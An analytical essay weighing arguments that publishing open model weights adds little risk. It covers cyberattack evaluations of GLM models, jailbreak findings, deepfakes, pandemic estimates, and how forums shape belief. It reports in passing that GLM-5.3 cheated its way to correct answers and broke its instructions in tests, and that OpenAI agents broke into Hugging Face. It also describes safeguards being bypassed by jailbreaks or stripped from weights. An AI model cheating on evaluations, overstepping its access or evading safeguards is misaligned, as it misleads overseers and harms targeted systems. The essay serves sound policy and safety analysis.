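Members of open-source AI communities give five main reasons for thinking that publishing weights adds little danger. They argue that bad actors exist whatever developers publish, other models already offer the same abilities, openness helps defenders, earlier releases caused no catastrophe, and nobody can stop release. Each reason is sound for some harms but weak for others, and several have weakened since 2024 because models have improved.

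### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. The 25 authors included people from Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta and Mozilla as well as academics, so members of the communities can't easily dismiss the method as the work of opponents. The authors tried it on the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically:

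1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, lone hackers, small groups or governments would run a tool over a program until it found a flaw they could use.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had used automated tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
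3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They also run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search for flaws with an open model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, but would struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
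5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Language models could make fuzzers more thorough and explain what a piece of malware does, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The estimate holds only if defenders keep better tools than attackers and use them, and if stronger models don't tip the balance towards attack.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk of this kind in early 2024. They did not extend the conclusion to writing malware, which they thought needed its own analysis.

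They also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of the studies incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study can still be right, though it doesn't show by itself that open models add harm. Their paper doesn't prove that release is safe either, because a shortage of good studies leaves the size of the risk unknown. The method also doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

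In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have. They added that even a good comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because other people later fine-tune the model and may weaken its safeguards further.

The best-known papers on each side of the debate were partly about models that didn't exist yet. Seger and colleagues argued for caution in 2023, citing risks such as attacks on critical infrastructure, but Kapoor and colleagues judged that the paper's treatment of cyberattacks lacked evidence of marginal risk. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues argued that the benefits of publishing models outweighed the risks overall, and they encouraged developers to publish training and evaluation data too. The two positions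 were closer than they sound, since Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had so far done more good than harm. The models that worried Seger and colleagues have since begun to appear, at least for cyberattacks.

### Is the same ability available elsewhere?

Government institutes have tested open and closed models on the same computer attacks, so for this risk we can check whether a release only repeats what people can already do. UK AISI, the British institute that estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require a decade of security experience. On these tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older.

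The other test was an attack on simulated computer networks. The main network had about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

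Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. A criminal could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Opus run, which may make up for its weaker performance.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at computer attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It did better at finding and investigating flaws, where the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source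 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

These gaps understate what an open model offers a criminal. To measure the closed models' full ability, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face. A criminal using a closed model has to get past those safeguards, but one who has downloaded GLM-5.2 doesn't. In a separate test with safeguards on, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten tasks that simply involved building an attack. An open model that is six months behind in tests may therefore be the most useful one a criminal can get.

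How much risk releasing a model adds depends on how well closed developers guard their own models. Some guard them badly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, by Far.ai, a nonprofit. The testers discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Criminals also steal access to other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Both cases support the communities' argument, though a closed developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of one, and the owner of a hijacked model can cut off the thief's access.

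### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox attacks

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay, and the model was the first real test of Anthropic's prediction that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%. It was worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Mythos 5's 78.0%. When Z.ai gave both models six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

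A score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers may have set up the benchmark differently. It is also about two and a half times CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar jump, judging GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

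It is less clear whether open models as a group are catching up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an Epoch AI index. That is no better than UK AISI's range for GLM-5.2, but the two groups used different tests. Even a steady gap wouldn't be very reassuring, because if open models always trail by six months, whatever closed models could do in April will be available to everyone by October.

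In September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that the release had significantly increased what malicious people could do, and acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it chose a comparison in which closed models were almost certain to do better. The percentages also matter less than they seem to, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The report's claim about the model's ability deserves more trust, because it is supported by the Japanese institute and CAISI, neither of which sells models. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for computer attacks.

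A model that cheats on a benchmark may also be less skilled than its score suggests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that tests by the security company Irregular included successful multi-stage attacks, but also cases in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions.

Cheating can't explain GLM-5.3's results in the most concrete test, which required a working attack on real software. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repaired code becomes public before most users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to build such attacks against six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public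 when each version came out.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each time, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded, without a click or a download. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one case, GLM-5.3 found a way to read and alter the browser's memory but ran into another layer of protection. It kept diagnosing crashes and dropping failed approaches until it had combined several steps into a complete attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

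Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which many petty criminals could afford. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. Somebody starting from nothing would have to pay part of that larger sum, at least until someone else published a working set-up. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending, though the researchers don't rule out success with better instructions or a stronger open model.

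These results change two of the six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' analysis. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that an open model could automate an attacker's search for flaws. There is now good experimental evidence that one can both find flaws and build the attacks that exploit them. The assumption that stronger models wouldn't shift the balance between attackers and defenders also needs to be re-examined, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. GLM-5.3 very probably did give new people the means to attack an up-to-date browser, which used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model.

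### Bad actors and what they can do: sexual deepfakes

Members of r/LocalLLaMA argue that bad actors will exist whether or not anyone publishes models. This is true, but the amount of harm also depends on how many of them can do what they want. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would like to humiliate someone with a fake sexual image, and only 20 of them can edit a photograph convincingly. If a free program lets 500 of the 1,000 do it, the number of capable bad actors rises 25-fold, even though the total number of bad actors stays the same.

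In their second worked example, Kapoor and colleagues asked what open image models had added to the already serious problem of sexual deepfakes. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models added the ability to train a version on photographs of one person. Once somebody has shared that version, people without technical skill can make as many pictures of that person as they like on an ordinary laptop or even a phone.

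By early 2024, people had used open models to create vast numbers of these images, and Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with identifiable victims. The researchers judged the marginal risk "considerable" and thought defences would be hard to build. They also feared that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse would overwhelm the police. The low-risk judgement was already wrong about such images when many forum members were making it.

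Kapoor and colleagues write that closed developers can enforce limits, but the comparison with open models depends on whether they do. A supporter of open models could argue that a closed image service with careless owners would do just as much damage. Even then, a government can fine the service or order it to change, while nobody can change the copies of a model on private computers.

The evidence doesn't count against open models in general, since a model that only writes text or code can't make these pictures. Even for image models, Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the versions people have tailored for sexual images and the sites that spread the results, because the general models are already too widespread to withdraw. Removing ready-made versions would probably prevent some of the harm, since a lack of skill still held back some members of the MrDeepFakes forum.

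### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Open models help defenders. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the flaws that Z.ai says its models have found were in 269 software projects, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old. They include flaws in operating systems, browsers and network software that millions of people depend on. Their severity is uncertain, since SC Media rates 1,097 of them medium to high, while Axios describes over 1,000 as high or critical.

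But Z.ai announced these discoveries on the day it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights. It had run the models itself, and it could scan open-source projects for their maintainers, as it offered to do, without publishing the new weights. Fasano and colleagues report an even larger total for a closed model, Mythos Preview. They say the organisations to which Anthropic gave early access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The two companies may count differently, so the totals don't show which model is better, but they do show that a developer can help defenders a great deal without giving the weights to everyone.

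Open weights matter more to defenders whom no company has invited into its programme, and to those who can't send their data elsewhere. Hugging Face was in that position when it used GLM-5.2 to study the July break-in. Companies also publish small open models for specific defensive jobs. The Next Web mentions Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and Cisco's Antares models, which look for flaws in code. Defenders could use these even if nobody published a model that was good at attacking, so they do little to justify publishing one.

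Clément Delangue of Hugging Face goes further, arguing that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. Delangue is right that defenders can copy a repair as easily as attackers can copy a model. But a repair has to reach every machine, and the Firefox experiment shows how an attacker can exploit the delay. GLM-5.3 even used the public repair to find where to look. This complicates the argument that open-source software is trustworthy because anyone can read it, since in this case the attacker read the repaired code before users had the update.

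Defenders can adapt. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep a repair private until it is ready to ship, and ship it sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. A well-staffed browser maker can probably ship repairs more quickly than it does now. The owners of an old hospital scanner or a cheap home router, which may go years without an update, will gain much less from a model that finds flaws quickly. Openness therefore helps some defenders and exposes others, and no study has yet measured the net effect.

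Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. The delay between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one can make this true, if enough defenders get access to the closed model in that time. UK AISI describes the delay as preparation time.

### What an absence of disasters can show

Forum members can point out that people have warned about open models since GPT-2 and that nothing terrible has followed. How much this proves depends on how often the predicted harm would occur if the warning were true. If a release were going to cause ten extra major attacks a month, two quiet months would be almost impossible, so they would nearly refute the prediction. The same two months would provide almost no evidence about a harm expected once in 300 years.

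Computer attacks are frequent enough for the record to be informative. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has tried to read that record honestly. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's release, he argued that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. After that, security workers saw a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which they called "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain.

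In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but wrote, "I'm nervous about it." He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handles software, and that some safety advocates had described this period reasonably. He also compared others' stronger forecasts with events. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster", but two months after an open model approached Mythos's ability, no disaster on that scale had happened.

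Lambert has a good case against the most alarming predictions. As he points out about the Firefox attack, a criminal with an exploit still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from what it steals. But Black October is hard to interpret either way. We can't tell from a count of disclosed flaws whether attackers or defenders found them, or whether they used an open model, a closed one or none. A rise in disclosures can even be good news, if somebody is now repairing flaws that were there all along.

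It is just as hard to tell whether recorded attacks used open-weight models. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it take actions, and "open-source" may describe only the software. Markovic, who reported on hijacked models, doesn't say whether they were open-weight either. The developer of a closed model can search its own logs after an attack, but nobody keeps such logs for a model that runs on a criminal's computer, so some misuse of open models will never appear in the statistics. The lack of many confirmed cases is evidence against very large and obvious harm, but only weak evidence against moderate harm.

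### Biology, where the record says least

The most discussed danger in biology is that a model might help an amateur start a pandemic. In 2024 the evidence that models added to this risk was thin. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from that year which found that language models gave people little more of the relevant information than the internet did. They also note that information may not be the main obstacle.

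The models then improved, and in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that several leading ones outscored expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge. He doubted that anyone could rule out these models substantially helping an amateur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. A model's high score on a written test doesn't mean that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work, so these findings show that the danger is possible but don't show that it is large.

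Greenblatt tried to estimate its size. He compared a world with open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to one in which only well-guarded closed models had that ability. He guessed that publishing the open-weight models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over many possible years, with no deaths in nearly all of them and millions in a few. He used COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as his model for such a pandemic, and thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

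An extra 0.1% chance a year would give 30,000 expected deaths, so Greenblatt's total requires a probability nearer 0.3% or a deadlier disease. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people would try. One commenter objected that terrorists seldom choose the most destructive plan. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a lot, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small.

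If the true figure is 0.3% a year, the chance of three years passing without an extra pandemic is just over 99%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that Greenblatt was right or that the risk was zero should, after three quiet years, still think there is a 49.8% chance that he was right. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence that this risk is low, although it is some evidence in the case of computer attacks.

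Greenblatt rejects the judgement that release carries little risk, but partly sides with the people who hold it. Despite the death toll he estimates, he thinks publishing such models is probably worth it, because he puts the chance that AI systems will seize control from people at roughly 30%, and open weights help independent researchers study how to prevent that. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for release, but he advises people who fear an AI takeover not to campaign against releasing models at this level of ability.

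The weak point in the case for open weights is the size of the benefit to safety research. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could release capable small models and withhold the largest without much loss to research. Greenblatt replied that the value was uncertain, but that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter model and would probably move to bigger ones. He also accepts that the case for open weights would be much weaker if closed companies gave researchers better access.

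A developer can test for this danger before publishing. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers took the role of a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer attacks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of danger. It might have added slightly, but not substantially, to what people could already do in biology with existing open models.

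This is much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses, because it accounts for what users will do to the weights. It also follows the marginal-risk method by comparing the model with both open and closed alternatives. Its weakness is the use of o3 as a standard for comparison. Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that a well-prompted o3 could already give amateurs substantial help, so a model weaker than o3 isn't necessarily safe. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

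Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which was Sanfilippo's answer to the biological problem. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models knew much less about the hazardous subjects and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than it takes to remove ordinary refusals. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Sanfilippo had counted on the limited length of prompts to prevent this, so the result weakens his answer but does not refute it.

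Greenblatt guessed that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third, which on his figures would still leave more than 30,000 expected deaths a year. He thought checks by the companies that make DNA to order could do more. If they all checked their orders and customers properly, he expected most of the risk from amateurs at this level to disappear, whatever developers published. This would be a rare way for society to make open release safer without restricting it.

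Public evidence is sparse for the open models people actually download. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not test whether the answers were correct. Anyone claiming confidently that such a model adds little biological risk, or that it is deadly, would need tests like OpenAI's.

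### Whether anyone could stop release

The claim that nobody can stop release is true of models people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing existing image models even if future ones have strong safeguards. But few organisations have the money and computing power to train a leading model, and each of them chooses whether and when to release its models and what to leave out of the training data.

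The argument is strongest when applied across borders, because one country's rules would not bind developers in another. If a Chinese company will publish an equally capable model next month, an American company that holds back prevents only a month of harm. That month may still be valuable for people repairing software, who can do a lot in that time, but it is worth much less in biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer. Like the deepfake developers' reasoning, the argument also has the weakness that every developer can make it about the others.

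If release were unstoppable, that would be a reason to spend money on defence rather than on bans, as Uren recommends, but it would not make release low-risk. The amount worth spending on defence would still depend on how large the risk is.

### Which releases the judgement fits

Most models on Hugging Face are small or do one narrow job, and none of this evidence suggests that another translation model or document sorter adds significant danger. The main exception is an image model tailored to produce sexual pictures of a real woman. The harm it does her has little to do with its size, since it can run on a phone and be far less capable than the best closed models.

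The low-risk judgement was reasonable for the large language models of 2024. It was also defensible for GLM-5.2, which was useful for finding flaws but much weaker than the best closed models at exploiting them. It is hard to defend for GLM-5.3 on computer attacks, because that model can break into a current browser for $1,000, though its release hasn't caused a disaster and the total harm may turn out to be modest. In biology, the judgement is unproven for any model near the level that worries Greenblatt, but it is more plausible when the developer has filtered the data and tested a deliberately altered copy.

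Even Greenblatt thinks publishing a model would probably do more harm than good once it can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. He has the same worry, with less certainty, about models that could speed up the design of new biological weapons. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. The developer of such a model could no longer argue that people can get the same ability elsewhere.

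## Self-selection, social influence and the truth of the belief

A forum can come to agree that releasing models carries little risk because members are persuaded or because those who disagree leave. Suppose 100 people join a forum, and 70 of them already believe the risk is low. Over the next year, nobody changes their mind, but half of the other 30 get tired of being outnumbered and leave. The forum now has 85 members, 70 of whom believe the risk is low, so agreement has risen from 70% to 82%.

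A second forum also starts with 100 people, 70 of them convinced. Nobody leaves, but 12 of the 30 doubters change their minds, which again brings agreement to 82%. A survey at the end of the year would give the same result for both forums, although people changed their minds only in the second.

Comparing newcomers with veterans wouldn't help either, because on both forums 70% of newcomers and 82% of veterans hold the belief. Early members may also have differed from later arrivals before they joined. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) suggests that people who found Reddit in its first years were unusually likely to be the sort it attracts. To separate persuasion from departure, a researcher would have to question the same people when they joined and again a year later, including those who had left by then.

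Some newcomers have no opinion about the risks of releasing models. A person who visits r/LocalLLaMA to find out which model fits on a graphics card may never have thought about misuse. If she comes to believe there that the risk is low, the forum has influenced her, even though she had no earlier view to change.

No known study has followed members of r/LocalLLaMA in this way. Lee and colleagues read a sample of threads without tracking individuals, so their work can't show whether the forum changed anyone's views.

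### Shared traits and shared news

Even following the same people over time doesn't separate self-selection from social influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of a boy called Ian who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, but the boys may also have become friends because they both enjoy thrills, or they may both have jumped because the bridge was falling down.

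The falling bridge stands for any event that affects everybody at once. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. When OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, many people may have become more suspicious of closed companies in the same week. Their opinions would have moved together even if they had never read one another's posts.

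The love of thrills is harder to account for, because researchers often can't observe such a trait. Suppose two forum members follow the same threads because they both distrust large companies. One dismisses a warning from Anthropic in May and the other dismisses it in June. Because both posts come from the same distrust, the May post would predict the June post even if the June writer had never seen it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't in general distinguish the effect of a shared trait from influence. Researchers need to measure the relevant trait or make strong assumptions about it, unless they can run an experiment.

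Ignoring similarity can make influence look much larger than it is. Aral and colleagues studied how users of an instant-messaging network took up a new online service, comparing people who were alike in 46 recorded ways. According to *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, they could attribute at least half of the adoptions to similarity between connected people. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, likewise found less peer influence after matching people by tastes inferred from their earlier choices.

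Researchers could avoid the problem by recruiting, say, 1,000 people who have just started running models at home and inviting a random half of them to join r/LocalLLaMA. Because the invitations would be random, both halves should have similar traits and see the same news. If the invited half saw less danger in open release than the other half a year later, the forum would probably be the cause, provided the researchers also questioned those who had declined or left.

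A surprising event can also help if someone recorded opinions beforehand. Researchers could have surveyed forum members and similar non-members before the experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox, and again a month after its publication. If the groups had started with the same views and only the non-members became more worried, discussion on the forum might have reduced the news's effect on members. An unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain the result, so the surveys would provide weaker evidence than a random invitation would.

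### What studies of Reddit have found

Several studies of Reddit come closer to separating self-selection from social influence, though none of them measured opinions about AI. In *Pathways to conspiracy*, Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019) examined what 15,370 users wrote before they became active on r/conspiracy, a forum about conspiracy theories. They matched each user with someone who never posted on r/conspiracy but whose first Reddit comment was in the same forum as that user's first comment and within 24 hours of it.

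Before their first post in r/conspiracy, its future users already wrote more about crime, stealing and law than the comparison group, and 2.4 times as many of them had posted in political forums. This is good evidence of self-selection, because r/conspiracy couldn't have caused these earlier differences unless people had been reading it without posting. But within the political forums the two groups used much the same language, so part of the overall difference came from where they had been posting. The method would work for r/LocalLLaMA, whose members may have written about AI elsewhere before their first post there.

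In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) used all 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit up to the end of 2018. They placed forums on a left-right scale based on the users the forums had in common, then tracked how far towards either end people commented. Before 2016, 1.9% to 3.3% of users moved substantially towards an extreme over a year. The figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016, the month of the American presidential election.

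Much of that year's polarisation came from people who were new to political forums. If they had arrived with the previous year's average position, the overall rise would have been less than half as large. Existing users' positions shifted too, but groups that had started in different years shifted at the same time, which suggests that they were reacting to the election rather than to time spent on Reddit. The study measured where people commented, so it would miss anyone whose views hardened while they stayed in the same forums.

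People may also adapt what they say without changing what they think. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied 65 political forums that were consistently ruder or politer than average. On r/NeutralPolitics, a program rated 4.2% of comments as toxic, compared with 22.2% across all the political forums. People who joined had been only 2.9 percentage points less toxic elsewhere than people who didn't, but their first comments there were 13.2 points less toxic than what they had been writing elsewhere.

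They hardly changed after that first comment, and they remained as rude as before in other forums. Across the 65 forums, self-selection accounted for about 28% of a forum's difference from the average, and adjustment before the first comment for about 59%. Members of r/LocalLLaMA may likewise fit their remarks to the audience. Someone who scoffs at a safety warning there might discuss it seriously at work, and the forum's comments would then exaggerate how much its members agree. But people can adjust their politeness more easily than their factual beliefs, so these proportions may not apply to beliefs about risk.

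People also tend to use the vocabulary of the communities they join. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) modelled people's comments in 112 Reddit communities as a mixture of the community's vocabulary and that of their previous communities. The mixture predicted new comments slightly better than assuming that everyone fully adopts the local vocabulary, and much better than assuming that nobody does. In a comparison of nine communities, long-time users conformed more than newcomers. They may have learned the vocabulary, or people who didn't take to it may have left. A person can also say "uncensored" without holding any view about risk.

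Changing their minds can lead people to join or leave a community. According to *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022), people who reported a change of opinion were more likely to join or leave certain political forums afterwards. These changes tended to be larger for forums that used more propaganda-like language, with correlations of 0.46 for leaving and 0.39 for joining. A member of r/LocalLLaMA who became worried about open release might leave in the same way, and a later survey of members would then miss that person's change of mind. Hostility can also drive people out. Kellogg Insight's *Trolls Poison Political Discussions for Everyone Else* reports that combative users push more agreeable ones out of political discussions, which makes the public look more divided than it is.

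Judging by evidence from forums about politics and conspiracies, r/LocalLLaMA probably attracts people who already like open models more than it converts opponents, and newcomers probably learn there how members talk about the models. But many people join those other forums with firm views, while few newcomers to local models are likely to have a settled opinion about marginal risk, so influence may matter more among them than in politics.

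### When a belief's origin counts against it

Whether self-selection or social influence is stronger, the low-risk judgement could still be true. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease. Kahane points out that even if this were correct, a critic would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A critic commits this fallacy if their only argument against the low-risk judgement is that hobbyists believe it because they like free models.

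But a belief's origin sometimes weakens the case for holding it. Someone who chose a belief by flipping a coin has no reason to keep it once she remembers doing so, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls such a process "off track". His more realistic example is a doting mother who admires what her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

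An argument of this kind, called a debunking argument, has two premises: a certain process explains why somebody holds a belief, and that process doesn't track the truth. If both are true, the person isn't justified in holding the belief, though it may still be true. The process also has to explain the belief fully, so that the person doesn't hold it even partly for good reasons. A hobbyist might adopt the low-risk judgement because his friends hold it, then read the government tests of GLM-5.2 and find that they support it for that model. If he now holds the belief because of the tests, the fact that he first got it from his friends no longer undermines it.

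Debunking also affects how strongly a consensus counts as evidence. Kahane cites a remark by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience. Philosophers largely agree that most people's reluctance to plug in refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Mulgan observes that many undergraduates aren't convinced, and that few of those students become philosophers. The agreement among philosophers therefore partly reflects who stayed in the subject.

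The rise from 70% to 82% agreement on the invented forum that lost half its doubters is likewise no evidence about risk, because nobody learned anything. On the forum where 12 people changed their minds, the rise might be some evidence, depending on whether they saw good evidence or wanted to fit in.

### Identity, incentives, distrust and votes

To apply the debunking test to these communities, we can ask whether a member would judge release to be low-risk even if it were dangerous. To the extent that the judgement comes from identity, they would, because the ideal that anyone may run software for any purpose doesn't depend on how much harm a model can do. A member who accepts the judgement only to protect that ideal would accept it as readily for GLM-5.3 as for a translation model, and wouldn't be justified in either case. But identity is seldom the only cause. Its effect in the experiment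 by Stagnaro and colleagues was modest, so evidence could still have a large influence.

Incentives explain support for release more clearly among companies than among hobbyists. A chip seller would profit from release even if it were dangerous, so its support is weak evidence that release is safe. Unpaid contributors have less to gain, so it is harder to show that self-interest explains their belief.

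A member who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of the company's record is still responding to evidence. She would take the warnings more seriously if the record improved, and an independent tester could change her mind. But if she decides that anyone who reports a danger must be working for the closed companies, no finding could count against her belief that releasing models carries little risk, and her confidence in it would not be evidence that it is true.

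Votes on a forum are reliable only about things the voters can check, such as a program's speed, and they can't check how often models are misused. The forum's silence about misuse is therefore a poor reason to conclude that it is rare. Someone who uses the forum only to choose models, and judges the danger from published tests, doesn't have this problem.

### The same pressures among people who judge release dangerous

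Closed-model companies' warnings are also weak evidence of risk to the extent that the companies would issue them about harmless models too. But commercial interest doesn't determine everything they say, since OpenAI signed the letter supporting open weights and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese open models.

The best-known forum for people who worry about AI is LessWrong, founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and votes from members with high scores count for more, which gives established members extra influence over which views others see. A well-received warning can bring its writer a reputation and perhaps a job, while people who think AI is harmless have little reason to take part. Agreement on LessWrong that AI is dangerous should therefore be discounted as much as agreement on r/LocalLLaMA about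 openness.

New technology seems to change what LessWrong members discuss. Among 884 posts on AI risk and alignment, the share mainly about present-day dangers, such as criminals misusing a chatbot, rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after. A computer program sorted the posts and many were ambiguous, but a shift also appeared under stricter measures. These figures don't show whether members raised or lowered their estimates of the danger, or whether the same authors changed subject. Members becoming less worried after a reassuring result would be better evidence that the forum's views track the truth.

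Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had answered surveys of the movement in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and only seven lowered it from that level.

Self-selection can't explain that change, because the same people answered every survey. But the sample leaves out anyone who left the movement or skipped a survey, and there was no comparison group of outsiders. AI also advanced in those years, so members may have been reacting to events rather than to one another.

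The same report shows that comparing newcomers with veterans can be misleading. Newcomers were less likely than veterans to favour work on global poverty in 2015, but more likely to by 2017. Someone who looked only at 2015 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about how membership affects people from someone who looked only at 2017.

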